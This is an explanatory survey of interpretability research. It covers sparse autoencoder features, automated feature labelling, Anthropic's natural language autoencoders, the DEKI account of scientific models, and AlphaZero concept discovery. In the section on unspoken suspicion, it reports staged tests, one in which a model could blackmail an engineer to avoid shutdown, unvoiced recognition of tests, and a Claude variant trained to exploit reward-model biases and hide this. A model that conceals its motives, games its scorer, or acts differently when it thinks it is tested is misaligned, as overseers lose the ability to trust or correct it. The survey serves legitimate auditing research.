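In the interpretability test, a language model wrote a description of each entry based on text that strongly activated it. A second model used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated the entry. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

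The soft-frozen version, which produced most of the high scores, is only partly random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn towards the feature until their cosine is about 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore move the entries much closer to real features, but not all the way.

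Stricter freezing hurt performance more. With a completely frozen decoder, BatchTopK explained at most 57% of the variance and scored about 0.56 on changing facts. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability. So training matters, but it improves scores on the usual tests much less than one would expect if those tests measured whether the dictionary contains the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

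### Splitting and absorption

The categories also depend on the size of the dictionary. An entry for mathematics in a small dictionary may split into separate entries for algebra and geometry in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one entry for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". This split does little harm if people notice that the two entries belong together.

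But an entry can split even when the data contain no finer categories. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two entries.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. It happens when one feature implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it must start with S. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ be a perpendicular direction for "short". The activation is w₁ for "sun" and w₁ + w₂ for "short". A dictionary with the entries w₁ and w₂ reconstructs both activations exactly. The penalty is λ for "sun" and 2λ for "short", which needs both entries.

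If we now replace the second entry with the combined direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2, that entry alone can rebuild "short" at a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The entry for "starts with S" has to stay inactive on "short", so the encoder can compute its activation as (w₁ − w₂)·h, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The reconstruction is still perfect and the loss is lower, but the first entry now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

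Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". An entry for variants of "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. Switching that entry off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

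They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. By the same mechanism, an entry that seems to mean "bird" could be inactive on blue tits, and an entry that seems to detect deception could miss particular kinds of deception. People who check only the examples that activate an entry most strongly won't find these gaps.

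One remedy, the Matryoshka design, trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the general entries have to rebuild the activations without help from the specific ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, this cut the absorption rate for first letters in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. But Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the artificial features, so reducing absorption doesn't solve the other problems.

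### Two runs, two dictionaries

If two training runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries, the dictionaries can't both be the correct list of the network's features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and nearly the same values of *z* for each input. The order and signs of the entries may differ.

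Even when two runs learn the same directions, they can assign them different values. Suppose we add d₄ = (0.8, 0.6) to the three directions in the earlier example. The activation (1.4, 1.4) then equals both 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂ and d₃ + d₄. If the design allows two active entries, it permits either sum, so two runs with the same dictionary could describe this input with no active entries in common. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries on some inputs.

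They propose three remedies, published in May 2026:

- Entries may take negative values. Otherwise dictionaries often waste space on pairs of opposite directions.
- Training penalises overlap between directions that are likely to be active together.
- The encoder computes its answer in five steps, because a single step is often too simple to find the best combination of entries.

The second remedy aims at the condition

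(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ and for combinations of entries that occur in the data. The four directions above fail it badly. Subtracting one description of (1.4, 1.4) from the other gives z = (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), for which Dz is zero although *z* is not. Nelson and colleagues proved that an SAE is nearly identifiable if it meets the condition, rebuilds its data accurately and has sufficiently varied data.

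The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed on which entries were active. The score is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. Each row adds one remedy to those used in the row above.

| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
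| Penalty on overlap | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

With 40 active entries per token, a score of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of them. On artificial data, the three remedies together made the runs almost identical. On real activations, the five-step encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution for this more complex encoder. Allowing negative values helped most on the language model, while adding the penalty helped most on the image model.

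Disagreement between runs may matter less than these scores suggest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites experiments in which the entries that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other entries had little effect individually and tended to cover the same few dimensions in different ways. But two runs could agree and still share a mistake, such as absorbing "starts with S" into "short".

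### Recovering, interpreting and using features

Defenders of SAEs can point out that most of this evidence concerns the claim that an SAE's entries are the network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates four claims: that an SAE recovers a known structure, that its entries have descriptions that correctly predict when they are active, that its entries identify computations the network really performs, and that its entries are useful for a task. Success on one doesn't imply success on another.

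Board games provide better evidence for recovery than random directions do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* summarises work by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a network that had learned from records of chess games. They used the SAEs' entries to reconstruct the board and scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on the same kind of network with random parameters. The entries therefore reflected something the network had learned. Linear probes scored 0.98, but someone has to specify in advance what a probe should look for.

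In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated directly from each entry's direction which output tokens it makes more likely. For about a quarter of the entries in two Gemma-2 models, these tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they then switched off such entries and measured how much the score changed for the token whose likelihood each entry raised most. The change was larger than for a comparable entry without a coherent group in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is partly a result of how they selected the entries, which was for pointing towards particular tokens. The proportion of a quarter also depends on thresholds they chose, and the entries without a coherent group may have other functions, such as directing the model's attention.

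An entry that is active when a model behaves in a certain way may be a poor choice for an intervention on that behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the entry ranked first by statistical association with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the entry ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but also proved the general point. Ordinary prompts show how the output responds only to the changes in activations that those prompts produce, and an intervention can push the activations in a direction that no prompt does.

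The researchers can avoid this problem because they can use the whole network to calculate how its output responds to a small change. When switching off an entry affected the answer's score, these calculations correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases across four combinations of model and SAE, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. Even a successful intervention may not show how the network normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route the network hadn't used before the edit.

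For practical tasks with a known target, simpler methods often outperform SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that tested ways to make a model write about a given concept without spoiling the text. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking in the prompt scored 0.894, directions computed from labelled examples 0.239, and SAE entries 0.165. A later study brought SAEs close to a fine-tuning method by choosing the entries more carefully, but prompting was still better. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the target is known. They consider SAEs more attractive when people want a vocabulary of features to reuse for many questions, including ones they haven't thought of yet.

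Marks and colleagues used such a vocabulary to improve a classifier, in an experiment also described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They trained the classifier to identify people's professions from the activations of the small language model Pythia-70M, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read through the 67 SAE entries that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random entries changed nothing. The researchers did not compare this with removing a direction fitted to gender labels, which might have worked just as well. Their method didn't need such labels, but it required a person who could tell from examples what each entry was about.

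## How extracted categories are put into words

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction and activation strengths but no name. A person could read examples for all 67 features that influenced the profession classifier, but dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Researchers therefore have language models write *labels*, short descriptions of what each feature responds to.

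### Writing and scoring a label

OpenAI researchers first automated this labeling in 2023, for the individual neurons of GPT-2. Usually, a language model writes a feature's label from passages that strongly activate the feature, as in Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability test. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful version. It groups documents by how strongly they activate the feature, adds a group that doesn't activate it, and draws ten documents from across the groups. It then takes a snippet around the token in each document where the feature is most active, marks every token where activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum, and prompts a small Gemini model for a description of at most 20 words.

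Researchers score the label by giving it to a language model, which predicts how the feature responds to new texts. In the same paper, the model has to sort 50 documents into the right activation groups. Yes-or-no tests are more common. In *detection*, the model decides whether a passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in a passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

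Test items can reveal the correct answer even without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint dated December 1, 2026, examined stored tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The activating examples for one GPT-2 feature were all 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token, while the marks in the inactive examples had been placed randomly. A scorer could therefore tell the two kinds of example apart by the position of the marks, without considering the label. Scores were higher on such stored snippets than on natural passages for 44 of 49 features, although the two sets also differed in other ways. The preprint concludes that how high a score is on these data reveals little about the label. It did not find that published rankings of features are wrong.

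### A label that fits only the strongest examples

Suppose a feature responds to seasonal movement and is active on 1,000 passages. The 100 passages that activate it most strongly are all about migrating birds. The other 900 are about farm workers who follow the harvest, herders who take their animals to summer pastures, and students who go home for the holidays. A model that is given only the strongest examples will probably label the feature "bird migration".

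The table shows how three labels would do in a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, if the scorer applied each label perfectly and none of the randomly chosen inactive passages were about travel.

| Label | Strongest active passages, random inactive ones | Random active passages, random inactive ones | Random active passages, inactive ones about single journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
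| Bird migration | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Travel | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Seasonal movement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Bird migration" scores 55% in the second test because it fits about 5 of the 50 active passages and excludes all 50 inactive ones. "Travel" is too broad, but this shows only when the inactive passages resemble the active ones.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against both mistakes. The model that writes a label gets up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test of the label includes passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any label as a hypothesis. They rate the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and as strong only if the label also passes tests with counterexamples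 and near misses.

### One label for many features

An accurate label may fit more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had labelled 101 features "plural nouns", although they noted differences among them. For example, some were active in algebra and others in several languages.

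McCann measures the problem in bits. Picking out one of N features takes log₂ N bits. If nₐ features share the label *a*, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ nₐ bits to find the right one. On average, a label therefore supplies

I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) · log₂ nₐ.

If two of four features share a label and the other two have their own, the labels provide 2 − (2/4) × 1 = 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify a feature. For the 722 features, they provide 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

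Detection scores don't reveal this problem because they depend only on the label and on which passages activate the feature. Two features that share both get the same score. McCann proposes giving the scorer two passages, one that activates only the feature being labeled and one that activates only a similar feature. The label has to fit the first passage better. A label that describes both features equally well scores about 50%. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much work as one detection score.

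The 82.1% figure may not hold for other collections. Many of the 722 features concern singular and plural. The labels also averaged only three words, so a 20-word description could distinguish features that these labels don't. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but did not test any.

### Bad labels and bad features

A label can be poor because the language model that wrote it missed a pattern or because there was no pattern to find. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help experts tell these cases apart and applies it to 16,384 features of Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the tool displays examples at four levels of activation, labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Three experts each made 138 to 168 judgments in about two hours, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the remaining features.

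Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Another 43% to 46% were "noisy", meaning that the examples had no coherent pattern, so rewriting the label wouldn't help. For 5% to 9%, the label missed a pattern in spelling or context.

The experts also found a few pairs of features that split one category arbitrarily. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked fine individually, and an expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two features.

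To check the diagnoses, one of the researchers relabelled 233 of the features with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Against these labels, a rule that used only automatic scores classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts were much better at recognising noisy features, but their full results were barely better overall. They scored 0.37 to 0.41 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones, while the rule scored 0.36. The experts' low overall score was mostly due to the classifier. Their own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those the classifier made for them scored 0.23 to 0.29.

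The 233 features were harder than average because the tool had sent ambiguous cases to the experts, so the classifier may have done better on the other features. But the classifier made nearly all of the 16,384 diagnoses, so the percentages are rough estimates. All three experts did agree that noisy features were the most common failure.

### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature can look noisy because its pattern lies in the model's output rather than in the passages that activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that makes a model write words associated with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. Kim and colleagues concede that such features may need their own category.

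Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly are not always a good guide for changing a model's behaviour. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that these labels usually predict activation better than labels based on output tokens, but are generally worse at describing how the feature affects the text the model generates.

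*From Input to Output* (2026) describes each feature both by the inputs that activate it and by its effect on the model's output. It finds the effect by strengthening the feature in contexts where it is already active and measuring which tokens become more likely. In a model's middle layers, this effect cannot be reliably inferred from the activating inputs or from the tokens that the feature's direction points towards. The two descriptions can therefore differ and both be correct, as with a feature that is active after "the capital of France is" and makes "Paris" more likely. A report that a model has "a feature for X" is incomplete unless it specifies whether X describes the feature's inputs or its effect.

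### From an activation to sentences and back

All these labels depend on a dictionary whose entries may be poorly chosen. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that needs no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The *verbalizer* turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text, and the *reconstructor* is trained to rebuild the vector from that text alone.

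Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector at a point in its prompt where the embedding of a token would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the vector came from. It reads the text, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its final state into a vector. The loss is

L = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(· | h),

where *h* is the activation vector scaled to length one, V is the verbalizer, *z* is the text and R is the reconstructor. The share of variance explained is calculated like a probe's R², by comparing this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation.

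Plain copies didn't work. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation from a deep layer in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the description. After this, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

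The next stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful outputs more likely, because ordinary gradient descent can't pass the reconstruction error back through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation h, and each text z receives the reward −‖h − R(z)‖². If four texts lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.35, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The same step updates the reconstructor to reduce its errors on these texts. A penalty helps keep the verbalizer's word probabilities close to what they were after supervised training.

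The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance for three Claude models. They take a lot of compute to use because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Good reconstruction from false text

Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "dog" and "horse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using the text. Every reconstruction would be the same. More generally, let *c* be any reversible recoding of texts. If the verbalizer writes c(z) instead of *z*, and the new reconstructor satisfies R′(c(z)) = R(z), the loss doesn't change. The loss therefore doesn't favour true descriptions over false ones, or English over gibberish.

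The supervised start and the penalty keep the text readable. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

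But the descriptions can be false when read in their ordinary sense. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude write deliberately false descriptions for the supervised stage. The resulting autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally, although a judging model rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible. Even in the normally trained autoencoder, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

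The false descriptions contained some truth, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so a few correct words may account for much of the reconstruction.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed claims one at a time in texts from a released autoencoder, for example by substituting a different name, and checked whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference, though the true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing had little effect on reconstruction, but masking the content words made it collapse. This suggests that reconstruction depends on the gist of a text and hardly at all on its details.

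Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the further problem that a description could identify a state but be wrong about what the state does. Suppose a text describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and also as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the second part could be false without lowering the score. Only an intervention on the state could test the second part.

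### False details

The errors are easiest to notice in claims about the text the model has read. For example, when the prompt was a rhyme about a carrot, the verbalizer's text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Zhang and Turner report that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, therefore recommends reading the verbalizer's texts for their themes and checking findings by other methods.

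In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. For each of the four autoencoders Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims.

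Yet a language model that read only these same texts from the verbalizer could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten options in 96.6% to 99.0% of cases. The 75% may also overstate the errors, because a correct claim about what the model is about to write, for example, can lack support in what it has read so far.

Lek and colleagues argue that the loss also fails to reward some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the reconstructor's best guess does not improve. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, the text helps by ruling out "up". In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness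 and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims in the texts and penalise false ones. The texts became vague when they did this throughout training. Doing it only in a final phase of 50 training steps substantially increased the share of accurate claims, with little loss on most other tests. They also found that longer training can make the texts less useful. For example, how well the texts indicated when a book was written improved early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

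### Claims that researchers could check

Some claims about a model's processing can be tested. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, the model's eventual rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

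h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on this model.

The edit shows that the direction extracted from the text can influence the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (background instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and adding the resulting vector made odd answers more common, even though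 the edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the state as the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that it might equally represent the instructions. The model's behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work on Anthropic's public service.

The best-supported finding involves a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the verbalizer's texts mentioned the language of the answer well before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the texts before that word, and the model still answered in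 Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

The researchers suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This confirmation is convincing because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. It supports the general theme of the texts, though not every sentence in them.

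### Checking for unspoken suspicion

Developers test how models behave in staged situations, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The results are hard to interpret if the model treats the situation as a test, and models don't always write that they suspect one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for suspicion in the activations. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations on Anthropic's website.

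Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made suspicion more or less likely in three ways and checked whether the readings changed accordingly:

- They compared tests with real use. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the models never voiced any suspicion. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.
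- They computed the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model is being tested and activations for a matched prompt. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the readings in all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests. The readings fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

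The percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test, partly because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each of 50 independent readings had a 0.6% chance of indicating a test, the method would flag 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26% of transcripts. The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant part of a long answer.

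Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to the three changes in the same way. The second comparison comes closest to answering this objection because it starts from an explicit statement about testing, but even that difference may partly reflect test vocabulary.

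Researchers can test an interpretation method better on a model that they have trained to have a known hidden motive. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents that investigated the model with a natural language autoencoder, but without access to the model's training data, identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The autoencoder can therefore reveal something that a model conceals, though it usually failed to in this test.

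## From a named category to a claim about the world

A label describes part of a network, so even an accurate one, such as "short DNA fragments", is not yet a claim about anyone's blood. Philosophers of science have long studied how people get from a model to a claim about its subject, mostly using maps, wooden ship hulls and systems of equations as examples. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides this process into denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation (DEKI).

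### Reading the Tube map

A model *denotes* its target if it stands for it, as the Tube map stands for the London Underground. Denotation is easy to arrange. Callender and Cohen argue that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. But nobody could learn anything about Madagascar by examining the salt shaker.

A model *exemplifies* a property if it has the property and also refers to it. A paint card, for example, has a certain colour and serves as a sample of it. The card is also rectangular, but it isn't a sample of rectangles. The Tube map exemplifies the colours of its lines and the order of the stations along them.

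The *key* translates the model's properties into properties of the target. On the Tube map, red stands for the Central line. Without the key, a reader might mistake the colour of the line on the map for the colour of the tunnels.

*Imputation* means attributing the translated properties to the target, for example by concluding that Central line trains stop at a certain station. The conclusion can be false. A model that puts the Earth at the centre of the solar system still represents the solar system, but inaccurately.

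A model M represents a target T if M denotes T and exemplifies properties P₁, …, Pₙ, a key turns these into properties Q₁, …, Qₘ, and M imputes at least one of the Qs to T.

An object is a model only if somebody interprets it as one. The Phillips–Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks, models an economy because its users match flows of water to flows of money and have a rule for how much currency a litre represents.

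### Why the key matters

Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, works through an example in which the key does more than match colours with names. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic declined, and predatory fish became more common relative to their prey. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations for the numbers of prey V and predators P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = baVP − mP.

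Prey multiply at rate r, and predators die at rate m. The parameter a is how often predators catch prey, and b is how many new predators each catch supports. In this model the two populations rise and fall in cycles, averaging V = m/(ab) prey and P = r/a predators, so the ratio of average prey to average predators is m/(br).

Fishing that removes prey and predators at the same rate ε lowers r to r − ε and raises m to m + ε. With r = m = 1 and b = 0.1, there are 10 prey for each predator without fishing. Fishing at ε = 0.2 raises this ratio to 1.2/(0.1 × 0.8) = 15. When fishing stops, the ratio drops back to 10, so predators become relatively more common, as they did in the war.

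In the model, fishing always raises the ratio of prey to predators. Real fish also die of hunger and disease, differ in age and size, and don't breed continuously, so it would be rash to make the same claim about the Adriatic. Nguyen suggests a key that turns the model's result into a weaker claim, that fishing makes the ratio more *susceptible* to rising.

### The objection about justification

Two travellers might each conclude from a Tube map that they can take a train to a particular station, one using this year's map and the other using an old map that shows a station that has since closed. Both maps denote the Underground, and both travellers use the right key and impute the result. The four steps therefore don't distinguish the traveller who has good grounds for the conclusion from the one who doesn't.

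The philosophers Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object to DEKI for this kind of reason. They argue that an account of representation has to block unjustified inferences and that DEKI can't "distinguish justified surrogative inferences from unjustified ones". Frigg and Nguyen (2022) quote and reject this charge in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*.

Frigg and Nguyen's defence, as Sartori explains it, distinguishes two ways an inference can be correct. An inference is *derivationally* correct if the person has read the model properly, which both travellers did. It is *factually* correct if the target has the imputed property. People can't establish this from the model alone, so they have to check the target or find other evidence. On this view, the four steps explain how a model yields a hypothesis, and they don't need to show that the hypothesis is true.

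Millson and Risjord have maintained their objection. With Kareem Khalifa, they propose that a model represents a target only if it supports scientifically justified answers to questions about the target. They name five requirements: the answer must be relevant to the question, scientists must have interpreted the model's parts appropriately, the model's values must come from measurements of the target, the result must follow from the model, and nothing may defeat the inference. Sartori replies that such inferences still presuppose that the model denotes the target, an assumption Khalifa, Millson and Risjord had hoped to avoid.

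Both sides of the dispute over the word "representation" accept that a claim about the world needs evidence from outside the model. For someone who wants to learn from a neural network, this agreement matters more than the dispute. Trained networks don't come with a guide to interpreting them, so researchers can be wrong about how to read a network as well as about the world.

### New ideas from a chess program

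AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It combines a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network, although the network had never been trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have.

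They defined a concept as a direction *v* in activation space that accounts for a plan. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had rejected. They then looked for the direction with the smallest entries that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t,

where zₜ⁺ are the activations after move t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ those of a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. A list of zeros would satisfy it trivially, so in practice there has to be some gap between the two sides. Suppose the required gap is 1, and the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, 0) after one move and (3, −1, 1) after the next. The direction (0.5, 0, 0) produces gaps of 1 and 1.5, and no direction with a smaller sum of absolute entries would do. The concept then depends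 on a single activation.

Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero picked different best moves, then filtered the candidates in two ways.

- *Teachability.* They collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, which they call prototypes. As a student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
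- *Novelty.* They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions of the activations for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

For the concepts in the published examples, students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This is good evidence that the prototypes had something useful in common. The evidence that the concepts are new is weaker, because the filter measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could still pass as new.

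Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
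| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

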